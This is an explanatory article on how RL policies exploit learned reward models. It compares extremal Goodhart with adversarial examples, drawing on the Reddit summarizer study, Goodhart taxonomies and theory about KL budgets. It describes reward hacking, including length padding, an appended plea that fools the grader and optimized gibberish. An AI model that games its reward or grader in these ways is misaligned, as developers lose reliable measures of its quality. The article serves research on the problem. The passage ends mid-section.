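# How policies exploit learned reward models: off-distribution search or adversarial examples

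## Learned reward models and the two descriptions of how they fail

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another model. Language model developers use one when they want a quality that no formula captures, such as the faithfulness of a summary, and it is impractical to have a person judge every output. They collect a limited number of human judgments, train the reward model to predict them, and then train a second model, the policy, to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

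A reward model only estimates the true reward, which is the quality its developers care about. A policy trained hard enough against the reward model tends to produce outputs that the model overrates. Its score keeps rising while the true reward stalls or falls, which is called overoptimization. Researchers explain this in two ways. One explanation, extremal Goodhart, is that optimization moved the policy away from the reward model's training data, to a region where a high score no longer indicates quality. The other is that the policy found adversarial examples, inputs that make the reward model err, like those found for image classifiers. Researchers dispute whether the comparison to image classifiers is more than a loose analogy. The first explanation suggests keeping the policy near familiar text, while the second suggests searching for outputs the reward model misjudges and retraining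 it on them.

### Fitting a reward model to comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained a model at OpenAI to summarize posts from the forum site Reddit. Hired labelers read a post and two candidate summaries and picked the better one; the published dataset holds 64,832 such comparisons. The reward model began as a language model that could already write summaries, to which the researchers added a final layer that outputs a single number. Write r(x, y) for that number, where x is the post and y the summary. Write y⁺ for the summary that the labeler preferred and y⁻ for the one that lost. Training minimizes the pairwise logistic loss:

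$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^{+}) - r(x,y^{-})\big)\big], \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The average is over the comparisons in the dataset. The function σ converts the difference between two scores into the probability that a labeler prefers one summary to the other, an assumption called the Bradley–Terry model. A difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. In the second case, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss if the labeler preferred the higher-scoring summary and 2.13 if not, so confident mistakes have the most influence on training.

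This loss depends only on differences between scores, so their absolute level is arbitrary, and Stiennon and colleagues set the zero at the average score of the human-written summaries. The loss is averaged only over summaries that labelers saw, so the network's score for any other text is an extrapolation. The researchers acknowledged that their reward model had limited capacity and had been trained on comparisons from a fairly narrow range of summaries, and that they did not know in advance how far one could optimize against it before its evaluations became useless. The labels were also noisy. Labelers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

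### Optimizing a policy against the score

The usual method is reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of an ordinary summarizer, writes summaries and receives a score for each, and an algorithm shifts its probabilities toward the summaries that scored well. On its own this would follow the score anywhere, so Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

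Here π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy is zero when the two give every output the same probability, and it grows as the trained policy concentrates on outputs that the starting policy rarely produced. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

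Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs from the starting policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy further. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved that the KL divergence of the resulting output distribution from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats. Stiennon and colleagues, among others, had earlier treated this expression as the exact value.

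A case with two possible outputs, adapted from one that Beirami and colleagues use, shows the quantities at work. Suppose a summarizer writes a short summary half the time and a long one half the time, and the reward model gives the long one a score of 1 and the short one 0. Best-of-4 sampling returns the short summary only if all four draws are short, which happens one time in 16. The new policy is long with probability 15/16, and its divergence from the old one is

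$$\tfrac{15}{16}\log\tfrac{15/16}{1/2} + \tfrac{1}{16}\log\tfrac{1/16}{1/2} \approx 0.46 \text{ nats}$$

The general bound for n = 4 is 0.64. As n increases, the true value never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the bound grows without limit. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can produce the same mixture. Under the policy that maximizes the penalized reward, each output's probability is its starting probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. With β at about 0.37, the long summary is again fifteen times as likely as the short one.

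Any single real summary is so improbable that the bound is close to exact for moderate n. The largest n that Stiennon and colleagues tried was 2,048, which gives a divergence of no more than 6.6 nats. Reinforcement learning can go much further, and one of their policies reached a divergence of 250. They also found that labelers judged a best-of-n policy and a reinforcement-learning policy with the same average reward-model score to be about equally good, although the reinforcement-learning policy was farther from the starting policy. Divergence therefore measures how far a policy has moved, but only roughly indicates how much its outputs have worsened. It is also measured from the starting policy, which may not resemble the data used to train the reward model.

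Stiennon and colleagues said their penalty both discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and keeps it from producing text too different from the reward model's training data. The second purpose already relies on the extremal explanation.

### A reward model that overpays for length

Bias toward longer text is a convenient running example. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit it by keeping only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), but their reward model was still biased toward longer text. When labelers had improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. Given a post's title and the same title written out twice, that model scored the single title higher in only 58.4% of cases.

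Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much a policy gains from such a bias. On a question-answering task, reinforcement learning raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. They sorted answers from before and after training into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each bin. Improvement within bins accounted for only 2% of the total gain in score, and the rest came from moving to longer answers. The within-bin share was 27% on a dialogue task and 53% on technical questions, so length explained less of the gain on those tasks.

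Rewarding length is partly justified, because a longer summary can cover more of the post, and labelers did tend to prefer longer summaries within the 24-to-48-token range. After a statistical correction for length, people still chose the summaries of the best policy in Stiennon and colleagues' study over the human-written ones about 65% of the time, roughly five points less than before the correction. The reward model had learned a real pattern in its data but seems to have given it too much weight.

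### The 2016 passage

Both explanations have roots in the list of six sources of reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). Reward hacking occurs when a system obtains a high reward in a way that satisfies the letter of the objective but misses the designer's intent. One of the six sources is "abstract rewards". Amodei and colleagues argue that a sophisticated reward function has to refer to abstract concepts, which neural networks will probably have to learn, and that such networks "can be vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples". More broadly, they add that a system may be able to exploit a learned reward over a high-dimensional space if that reward takes "pathologically high values" in even one of the dimensions.

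"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists Goodhart's law separately. A designer chooses an objective that seems to correlate well with the task, but the correlation breaks down under strong optimization. For example, a cleaning robot's reward might depend on how much bleach it uses. Bleach use ordinarily tracks cleaning, but a robot that maximizes it may pour the bleach down the drain.

The summarizer is hard to place in this scheme. A summary padded to four times its proper length doesn't resemble the adversarial counterexamples that Amodei and colleagues cite, which come from two papers about images with changes too small to see. Length could well be a dimension along which the score runs pathologically high, though, which would put the case under abstract rewards. The case also fits Goodhart's law, because the correlation between length and quality fails under optimization pressure, as in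 the bleach example. One could reserve Goodhart's law for measures that a designer picked by hand and abstract rewards for those that a network learned, but that would classify proxies by who made them without explaining how they broke.

Their list of remedies is also ambiguous between the two explanations. In one item, they say the system is in some sense in an adversarial relationship with its own reward function, whatever the kind of hack. A few items later, they treat adversarial counterexamples as one manifestation of reward hacking among several, so training against them could address only part of the problem.

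### Extremal Goodhart

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the phenomenon into four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, choosing the highest value of a noisy measure also selects for favorable noise, so the chosen option tends to be worse than its measured value, even on familiar inputs. In causal Goodhart, someone intervenes on the measure in a way that bypasses whatever made it track the goal. Adversarial Goodhart, discussed further below, involves another agent.

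Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *New paper*, an announcement of this work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches. Within the ordinary range of heights, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder and he needed leg braces to walk.

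Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. The first is model insufficiency, in which the true relationship is the same everywhere but the learned approximation is good only where there were observations. This happens, for example, when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms are small in the data. For the summarizer, suppose that the true quality of a summary of L tokens is L − L²/200, which peaks at 100 tokens and falls to zero at 200. Between 24 and 48 tokens the curve is almost straight, and a line through its two endpoints stays within one point of it. A reward model that had learned this line would look excellent on held-out comparisons in that range, but it would give a 200-token summary a score of about 134 when its true quality is zero.

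The other way is a change in regime, where the measure is accurate in the observed region but its relationship to the goal is different beyond it. In their simplest version, the goal G equals M + x while the measure M is at or below some threshold a, and M + y above it. They mention wind gauges that read systematically low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate. In the summarizer's case, extra words in a human-written summary usually add content, but once a summary covers everything in the post, extra words can only repeat or pad. Fitting the 24-to-48-token range more carefully might reveal the bend in a curve, but not a break that lies outside the range.

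*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) stresses that a proxy may fail with little warning. It can look sound under weak optimization and fail sharply once the optimization is strong enough to leave the range where the proxy correlates with the true objective.

### Two senses of "adversarial example"

The term "adversarial example" comes from research on image recognition. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) made a network misclassify images by changing them in a way a person could hardly perceive. They found the change by searching for whatever maximized the network's prediction error. The same change could also fool a second network trained on different data. In this narrow sense, an adversarial example is an ordinary input with a small change chosen to make the model err.

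*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed why having many input dimensions makes adversarial examples easy to produce. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, changing each input by a tiny amount ε in whichever direction raises the output will raise it by εmn. The total grows with the number of inputs, even though each change is too small to notice. Text has no exact equivalent because a word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so the closest thing is to swap or add a few words. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the narrow definition.

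Goodfellow coined the term "adversarial example" while helping to write the 2013 paper, but in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) he prefers a broader definition. It covers any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err, whether or not it started from a clean image. A photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag qualifies because he had looked for a strange setting that would fool the model. He adds that the field has no standard definition. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, also adopt the broad definition, and rank attackers by how much freedom they have. The most restricted attacker receives an image and may alter it only undetectably, while the least restricted may submit any input. A policy in training is close to the least restricted attacker, with the KL penalty as its main restriction. Gilmer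 and colleagues also call adversarial robustness an instance of Goodhart's law, which makes one of the 2016 items an instance of the other.

"Unrestricted" adversarial examples fall between these two senses, and they are still subject to some restrictions. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, define them as all images that look realistic to people and on which the classifier and a human judge disagree. This definition includes small-change examples as a subset. *SCOOTER* (2025) criticizes discussions of the term as imprecise and proposes a definition that drops the limit on pixel distance but still requires imperceptibility.

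A reward model outputs a score rather than a class, so the error that matters is overrating. In the narrow sense, an adversarial example for the summarizer's reward model is an ordinary summary with a small edit that raises its score without improving it. In the broad sense, it is any output, however bizarre, that a person or process selected and that the reward model overrates. This stretches the word "designed", because an attacker searches for errors, whereas a training algorithm searches for high scores and finds errors along the way. In this broad sense, practically every overoptimized output is an adversarial example, including the 200-token summary from the quadratic example. Saying that the policy found adversarial examples is then almost true by definition and explains very little, so only the narrow sense offers an alternative explanation to extremal Goodhart.

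The two explanations overlap, because adversarial examples are also off-distribution in the sense of being improbable. Goodfellow and colleagues remarked that classifiers fail at points with low probability under the data. An image with precisely arranged specks of noise is close to a normal photograph, yet no camera would produce it. The explanations differ in the kind of improbable input they describe. Off-distribution search finds inputs that are far from ordinary text in some recognizable direction, such as length, while adversarial examples are very close to ordinary text.

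### Adversarial Goodhart is a different thing

"Adversarial Goodhart" and "adversarial example" are easy to confuse because they share an adjective. Adversarial Goodhart, as Manheim and Garrabrant define it, requires an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever relies on the measure. MIRI's example is aspiring basketball players who lie about their height. An adversarial example is an input, such as a doctored photograph, rather than an agent with goals.

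Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with some further goal that a high score would serve. The policy doesn't fit this description, because training rewards it for the score itself. The nearest fit in the taxonomy is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a non-causal cobra effect, in which someone gives an agent an incentive tied to the measure, and the agent's own selection then produces regressional or extremal Goodhart. They classify this as adversarial, although the measure fails in one of those other two ways.

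Demski and Garrabrant think that adversaries could arise from optimization alone, because a large and rich enough search space is bound to contain some elements that carry out adversarial strategies. They expect these to appear only at higher optimization power than extremal failures do. We don't need this hypothesis to explain a summarizer that pads its output.

### One failure, told both ways

In the extremal description, the reward model learned from summaries of 24 to 48 tokens that longer is better, and optimization pushed the policy to lengths that labelers had never rated, where that rule was false. In the adversarial description, there were always easy edits that raised the score of a normal summary by adding words, and the policy learned to use them everywhere. The extremal description predicts that a summary of normal length gets a roughly fair score, while the adversarial one implies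 that it can be badly overrated too.

The Reddit summarizer gives some support to both descriptions. The policy that reached a divergence of 250 wrote summaries that Stiennon and colleagues describe as "clearly long, low quality, and full of idiosyncrasies". A person had written that he was 28, lived in San Jose and would like to learn gymnastics. The policy's version began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". No labeler had rated anything like it, which fits the extremal account.

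But the researchers also ran a small test by hand. They took summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice, and appended the question "What should I do?" Their smaller reward model scored the original summary higher only 34.3% of the time, so the added question was effectively an adversarial example in the narrow sense. The larger reward model did better, at 74.5%. Nearly all the printed samples from the overoptimized policy, which had trained against an earlier reward model of the smaller size, end in a plea like "pls halp".

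The match may be a coincidence. If it is not, the policy's strange summaries contained at least one trick that also raised the score of normal text. The trick probably began as a valid correlation, since many Reddit posts ask for advice and a good summary of one may well end with the question. One could test whether the plea raises the score in both kinds of text by removing it from the strange summaries, adding it to ordinary ones, and comparing how much the score changes in each case.

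## Arguments over which description fits

### Whether anyone chooses the input

The comparison with image classifiers has an obvious weakness, since nobody is attacking the reward model. In *The Goodhart Game*, a post on the forum LessWrong, John Maxwell (2019) argues that the analogy between adversarial examples and Goodhart's law is only an intuition pump. An adversary seeks errors, while an optimizer seeks high scores and may find errors along the way. The two situations are alike in that every model does poorly on some part of the input space, and perhaps in that both kinds of search lead away from the part where it does well. Maxwell thinks the existing terms, classification error and distribution shift, already cover this.

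He illustrates the point with two classifiers. One is right 99% of the time and the other 99.9% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If each can only answer yes or no, they disagree exactly when one of them is wrong:

$$P(\text{weaker wrong, better right}) = 0.01 \times 0.999 = 0.00999$$

$$P(\text{weaker right, better wrong}) = 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.00099$$

The two classifiers disagree on about one input in 91, and in ten out of eleven disagreements the weaker one is wrong. Anyone who has the better classifier can therefore collect "attacks" on the weaker one by running both and noting where they differ. Maxwell concludes that any model with an error rate above zero is vulnerable in theory, and that fully solving adversarial examples would mean getting every problem right.

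The example shows that errors are easy to collect, but it doesn't fit either explanation of overoptimization, because its inputs are unedited and come from the same distribution as the data behind the 99% figure. A policy in training leaves that distribution, and an accuracy figure holds only for the kind of input it was measured on, so the ten-in-eleven ratio doesn't carry over to the policy's outputs.

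In the comments, the reader Gurkenglas objected that the argument would count too many errors as adversarial examples. A cat detector that also labels close-ups of the sun as cats is worse than a perfect one, so comparing the two would turn up those close-ups. But the close-ups are far from any image an attacker would likely start from, and Gurkenglas did not think they qualified. Maxwell replied that he was using a broad definition similar to Goodfellow's, which the close-ups meet.

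The reply settles the wording but somewhat weakens the argument. It leaves open whether reward models also have errors a few edits away from inputs they score correctly, as the narrow sense of "adversarial example" requires, and whether policies find those errors.

His distinction between seeking errors and seeking high scores holds up better, at least for mild optimization. Suppose a good summary deserves 9 and gets 10, while a worthless one deserves 0 and gets 8. An adversary would pick the worthless summary because the reward model overrates it by 8 points, while an optimizer would pick the good one because it scores higher. But if no summary can deserve more than 10, the reward model must be overrating any summary that scores 40 by at least 30 points, and past a certain point the only way to raise the score is to find larger errors. *On "Conditions for Goodhart's curse"* (Mind, 2017)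 similarly observes that when quality is bounded and noise isn't, the candidates that look most promising are the ones with the most noise.

Mind disagrees with Maxwell, arguing that if an AI's estimate of value comes from a neural network and the AI controls the network's input, then maximizing the estimate is "the standard problem of adversarial examples", provided the input has many dimensions. Mind includes even picking the best of n candidates, treating it as an evolutionary search, whereas an image attack would normally follow a gradient. That is a fair description of the procedure, but the two searches differ greatly in what they can find. Best-of-n sampling can return only what the starting policy writes in n attempts. An attacker can use a gradient to find which of thousands of tiny changes to combine, and random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

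Maxwell would rather measure Goodhart failures directly, and proposes a contest to do so. A program receives labeled data from a hidden function, guesses which input maximizes it, and loses points according to how far the function's value at that input falls below the maximum. The organizers can add noise to the labels, let the program abstain for a score of zero, or confine it to a region with little labeled data. In the usual adversarial setting, the program must choose between two inputs that someone selected after inspecting the program, a special case that Maxwell finds artificial. He suspects that having more options makes Goodhart's law easier to overcome, since the program could return the best input in its labeled data. He concedes that this may not work when the right action depends on circumstances. The right summary depends on the post, so the best-rated summary in the Reddit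 dataset is useless for any other post.

### How a neutral search ends in error

*Goodhart's Curse*, an article about a term coined by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, explains how a search can select errors without looking for them. It builds on the optimizer's curse, a result from decision analysis that closely resembles regressional Goodhart. Under the optimizer's curse, the option with the highest estimated value is likely to be overestimated even if every estimate is unbiased, and the likely error grows with the number of options.

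The effect is worst when some estimates are much noisier than others. In the article's example, five actions are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. Another five lose $20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. If the noise is normally distributed, one of the losing actions has the highest estimate about 90% of the time. Gradient ascent also favors overestimated options, even though it doesn't list them, because following the slope of an imperfect estimate also means following its upward errors.

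The bad outcome in this example depends on the noise being unequal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a case in which the score equals the true reward X plus independent noise Z, both normally distributed. For each extra point of score, the expected true reward rises by

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)+\operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

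which is half a point if the two variances are equal. The true reward lags behind the score but never falls. In their experiments, where a larger "gold" reward model stood in for the true reward, it did eventually fall. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise had some other distribution or another kind of Goodhart effect was at work.

Both explanations of overoptimization can account for the unequal noise in the reward estimates. If errors grow with distance from the labeled summaries, the search moves away from them to where the estimates are worst. If large errors are scattered among ordinary texts, the search finds one of those texts instead. The optimizer's curse explains why a neutral search ends in error, but it is compatible with both explanations.

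### Agents that want a high grade

Another argument for the adversarial description concerns the agent's goal. Suppose an AI system has an actor that proposes plans and a grader that rates them, and its designers succeed in making the actor care only about the rating. Some AI safety researchers argue that this goal makes the actor search for adversarial inputs. The grader would wrongly give some possible plans absurdly high ratings, and the actor would prefer these to any plan rated correctly. This would happen even with a simple goal. A grader for planting flowers would be as exposed as a grader for human values if the actor were clever enough and could choose among enough real-world plans. The optimizer's curse would apply fully, since the actor seeks the highest rating across everything it could do.

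Proponents of this argument distinguish an agent that wants high grades from a network that merely learned from them. Training makes high-scoring outputs more likely, but the resulting network need not care about scores. The proponents compare two children who both start out behaving well at school. One cares about working hard, while the other cares about his mother's judgment that he is working hard and, as he grows cleverer, finds ways to impress her without working.

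The Reddit summarizer learned from a grader, but its behavior can be explained without assuming it had any notion of the reward model or wanted to please it. It wrote pleas for help because training had favored summaries like that. The argument about graders therefore doesn't by itself show that its outputs were adversarial examples. Training against a helper model is still risky. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) considers how much ability and incentive a main system would have to exploit the helper models used to align it, and finds a high risk of exploitation in many alignment proposals.

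The agent's motives affect which errors the search can find. Training can reinforce only what the policy has written, so the search reaches an error through a series of outputs, each scoring a little better than the alternatives. An agent that understood the reward model could work out an error in advance and produce it on the first attempt.

### Planners and reflective agents

Alignment researchers debated at length online whether capable agents would search for errors in their own evaluations. Those who thought they would argued that most agent designs contain a planner and an evaluator. A game-playing program, for instance, may use tree search to find the moves whose outcomes its value network rates highest. If the network overrates certain outcomes, the planner will tend to find them because it searches for high ratings. Only the designers would regard these outcomes as mistakes, since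 the agent's own evaluator rates them highly.

The opposing argument is that an agent plans by asking how to get food or a promotion, not by asking what would maximize its own evaluations. It draws its ideas from strategies that worked before, so most of what it considers resembles situations in which its evaluations were accurate. A reflective agent would also avoid ways of planning that it expects to mislead it.

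The participants tested this on an imaginary AI whose designers want diamonds but whose value function gives equal credit to a cheap imitation. A planner clever enough to invent new ways of making money or machines could presumably think of the imitation too, and would then mass-produce it. The counterargument is that the steps for making the imitation differ from those for making diamonds and were never rewarded in training, so the agent has no particular reason to explore them.

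One example in the disagreement involved drawing 10,000 pictures from a generative model of faces and keeping the five that a face classifier rates highest. One participant was willing to bet that all five would still be faces, because the generator hardly ever produces the meaningless images that the classifier would surely rate higher. The other replied that 10,000 samples provide little selection. Keeping the single best of them amounts to about 13 bits, and the bound for best-of-n sampling puts the divergence from the generator at no more than 8.2 nats. The method is safe only while it applies less selection than is needed to get an adversarial example out of the generator, and the exchange did not settle how much that is.

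Both participants accepted that an agent that evaluated every possible plan and chose the best would need evaluations without exploitable errors. They disagreed about actor–critic training, in which a policy (the actor) learns from a second network (the critic) that estimates future reward. One argued that if the critic overrates blue diamonds, the actor may pick up a general preference for blue and later reach for a bucket of blue paint. The other argued that the actor learns only from situations it has reached, so errors elsewhere in the critic can't influence it.

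This is the closest of their examples to a summarizer trained on a reward model, and in that case the two views conflict less than they seem to. A bias toward length works like the preference for blue. The policy can learn it from summaries a few words longer than usual and then apply it at lengths it has never tried. By contrast, ordinary training could reinforce a meaningless string that happens to score well only after the policy had produced something like it by chance.

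Other researchers doubted that the contrast between wanting good outcomes and wanting good grades would help designers much. Developers who try to make an agent value diamonds may reward pictures of diamonds by mistake, and the agent will then value pictures. The agent has nothing to exploit by its own values, but it still pursues a goal its designers didn't intend.

### Whether extrapolation is Goodharting

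In an online discussion of Garrabrant's categories, a reader objected to the extremal description, arguing that extrapolating beyond the range of one's data is not Goodharting at all. In the example under discussion, our ancestors benefited from nearly all the sugar they could find, but people ate harmful amounts once they could produce plenty of it. The reader wanted to keep the term for cases in which the measure and the goal diverge while one of them stays within its familiar range, as when an artificial sweetener provides sweetness without calories.

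The answer was that a mismatch between training data and later conditions counts as Goodhart's law only if optimization causes it. People's pursuit of sugar leads them to eat more of it than their ancestors did, enough that it stops being good for them. That fits Manheim and Garrabrant's broad definition, in which people use a metric so heavily that further optimization is ineffective or harmful. A padded summary resembles the sugar, while a summary of normal length whose score jumps when someone appends a question resembles the sweetener. The reader's narrower usage would reserve Goodhart's law for cases like the second, which are close to adversarial examples.

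*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* raises a different objection, that Garrabrant defines the adversarial category in terms of agents and most of the others in terms of statistics, which makes it hard to show that the categories don't overlap. Manheim agreed in reply that adversarial Goodhart was less clear than the rest. He also argued that every failure involving several agents is a single-agent failure caused by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On that view, calling an exploit adversarial identifies its cause but not how the measure failed.

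Krakovna and Kumar, in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort AI failures by the stage at which a system departs from what its designers want. They class badly designed proxies as extremal Goodhart. One of their examples is a boat-racing game where the agent circles to hit the same reward blocks repeatedly instead of following the course. They class tampering, in which the agent interferes with whatever determines its reward, as causal Goodhart. They mention learned rewards only under tampering, where the agent might interfere with the human feedback.

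Krakovna and Kumar don't explicitly classify a policy that finds overrated summaries, because such a policy doesn't change the feedback. Proxy design is the nearest fit. Extremal Goodhart fits a padded summary well, but it fits an ordinary summary with one misleading sentence less well, since that summary hasn't obviously left the region where proxy and goal are correlated. Krakovna and Kumar have a separate category for robustness problems, but their example, unsafe exploration, concerns the agent's behavior rather than errors in its reward. They are also unsure where adversarial Goodhart belongs, because an adversary can exploit any difference between the proxy and the true objective.

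### Four questions to put to an exploit

Much of this disagreement is about definitions. Four questions about an output that a reward model overrates have answers that don't depend on what the output is called. The table gives the answers each description predicts, using "adversarial example" in the narrow sense.

| Question | Off-distribution search | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| How improbable is the exploit under the training data? | Very improbable, and far from ordinary text | Improbable, but a few edits from ordinary text |
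| Do random inputs equally far away also score high? | Yes, if they lie in the same direction | No |
| Does a small change remove the error? | No, the error shrinks gradually | Yes |
| Do separately trained reward models share the error? | Yes, if it comes from a pattern in their common data; otherwise often not | Sometimes |

Both descriptions predict that an exploit will have low probability, so probability alone can't show which one fits. It helps to count the edits between the exploit and a text that labelers might plausibly have seen. Long texts are less probable than short ones simply because they contain more tokens, so the fairest comparison is with ordinary texts of the same length, with any unusual length noted separately. A quite probable exploit would count against both descriptions, because it would be an ordinary error, like those in Maxwell's example, that the policy had found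 by selecting among normal outputs.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that a leading reward model rates highly. The more successful of their two methods produced strings that scored 43.78 on average, compared with 17.48 for answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5. Strings of 2,048 random tokens averaged −3.42, and none outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the reward model's failure is not a trivial out-of-distribution effect.

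The control that Zhang and colleagues used shows that the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar, but extremal Goodhart doesn't require it to. A reward model could overrate every padded summary of 200 tokens and still give 200 random words a low score. A stricter control would keep the features that the optimized strings share, such as repeated fragments and a mixture of languages, and randomize the rest. The strings are also far from ordinary text, so they aren't adversarial examples in the narrow sense. Judged by the control that was used, they are both remote from ordinary text and highly specific, which neither description predicts on its own.

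When an exploit is a matter of extrapolation, a small change should leave most of the error in place. In the earlier quadratic example, the linear reward model gave a worthless 200-token summary a score of about 134. Cutting ten tokens lowers the score to about 127 and raises the true quality to 9.5, so the model still overrates the summary by nearly 118 points. With the appended "What should I do?", deleting four words removes the whole error. Fragility should be judged by how much of the error remains, because after thorough optimization almost any change will lower the score, whichever description is right. Even then, an extrapolation exploit just past a change in regime would look fragile, since a small step back would return it to the region where the measure works.

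In one of their attacks, Zhang and colleagues found something similar to fragility, as the score rose sharply when the reward model received the full response. Truncating the response would therefore remove much of the error, although truncation may not be a small change.

Checking whether reward models share an error is the least useful way to tell the two descriptions apart. Zhang and colleagues note that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on inputs unlike that data, so an extrapolation error may be unique to one model. But if labelers tended to prefer longer summaries, every model trained on their choices may learn to overvalue length. Adversarial examples also may or may not work on more than one model, since only some of Szegedy and colleagues' altered images fooled a second network. A shared error therefore points to a common cause, such as the data or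 the type of network, but does not show how far the exploit lies from ordinary text.

The way researchers look for exploits can also determine the answer in advance. Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier attack that searches for responses the target reward model rates highly but other reward models disagree with it about. Like Maxwell's comparison of two classifiers, this method misses errors that all the models share. If the classifiers' mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on only one input in 100,000. If the better classifier errs only where the weaker one does, both are wrong on one input in 1,000, and looking for disagreements will find none of those.

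## Theory: reward errors and the cost of reaching them

How far a policy exploits an error depends on how much the error raises the score and on how rarely the starting policy produces outputs that contain it. Several groups of researchers have proved theorems about this trade-off, and most write the score as U = V + Z, where V is the true reward and Z is the reward model's error. They usually measure the difficulty of reaching an output by the KL divergence from the starting policy. Because the theorems don't describe the text itself, they can give the KL divergence needed for an exploit, in nats, but not how much its wording differs from that of an ordinary summary.

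### Drifts and pockets

As an invented example, suppose the reward model for Reddit summaries gives too much reward for wordiness, and wordiness among the starting policy's summaries follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raising the mean by δ without changing the spread requires a KL divergence of δ²/2 nats from the starting policy. A shift of 3 standard deviations requires 4.5 nats, while a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation requires 0.005.

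Suppose the reward model also overrates a pocket, an isolated set of summaries that the starting policy produces one time in a million. Moving all probability into a set with starting probability p requires a KL divergence of −log p nats from the starting policy, which is 13.8 nats for this pocket. If labelers compared summaries from the starting policy, both the wordy summaries and the pocket are off-distribution, since that policy reaches a wordiness of 3 only about once in 740 summaries. But the policy can reach the wordy summaries through small steps that each add little divergence and raise the score, while summaries just outside the pocket score no higher than usual.

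Best-of-60,000 sampling has a divergence of about 10 nats. It hits the pocket with probability

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{60{,}000} \approx 6\%$$

If the score depended on wordiness alone, the same procedure would typically return a summary more than 4 standard deviations wordier than average. So 10 nats are almost always enough to reach an extreme of a smooth feature, but usually not enough to reach the pocket. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Whether or Where?*. If two reward models track quality identically except among the top-scoring fraction δ of outputs, the average true rewards under best-of-n differ by at most 1 − (1 − δ)ⁿ of the full range. A defect in the top millionth therefore has almost no effect on average true reward until n approaches a million.

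With a KL penalty, the outcome depends on the coefficient β. If the pocket earns 40 extra points of reward, moving there entirely raises the penalized reward only when 40 exceeds 13.8β, which requires β below about 2.9. The policy can also move only part of its probability. If all other summaries score alike, the best policy puts 2% of its probability in the pocket at β = 4, 38% at β = 3 and 99.8% at β = 2. Drift grows more gradually as β falls. If the score rises by s points per standard deviation of wordiness, the best drift is s/β standard deviations. A developer who lowered β in steps would see summaries getting wordier, but might get no comparable warning of the pocket.

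Policies with the same divergence from the starting policy can differ in how often they return summaries from the pocket. The best policy at β = 3 has a divergence of 4.6 nats. Drawing at random from the top-scoring 1% of summaries gives the same divergence, but returns a summary from the pocket only once in 10,000 draws.

Reaching adversarial examples in the narrow sense doesn't always require a large KL divergence from the starting policy. If the starting summarizer ended one summary in a thousand with a plea for advice, always adding the plea would require only 6.9 nats. A few edits can therefore turn an ordinary summary into a kind that requires a fairly small or a very large divergence to produce consistently, depending on how often the starting policy makes those edits itself.

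### Light and heavy tails

A reward model may have many pockets, with the largest errors in the rarest ones. The outcome then depends on how quickly the probability of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is heavy-tailed if this probability falls more slowly than any exponential:

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\Pr(Z>t)=\infty \quad \text{for every } a>0$$

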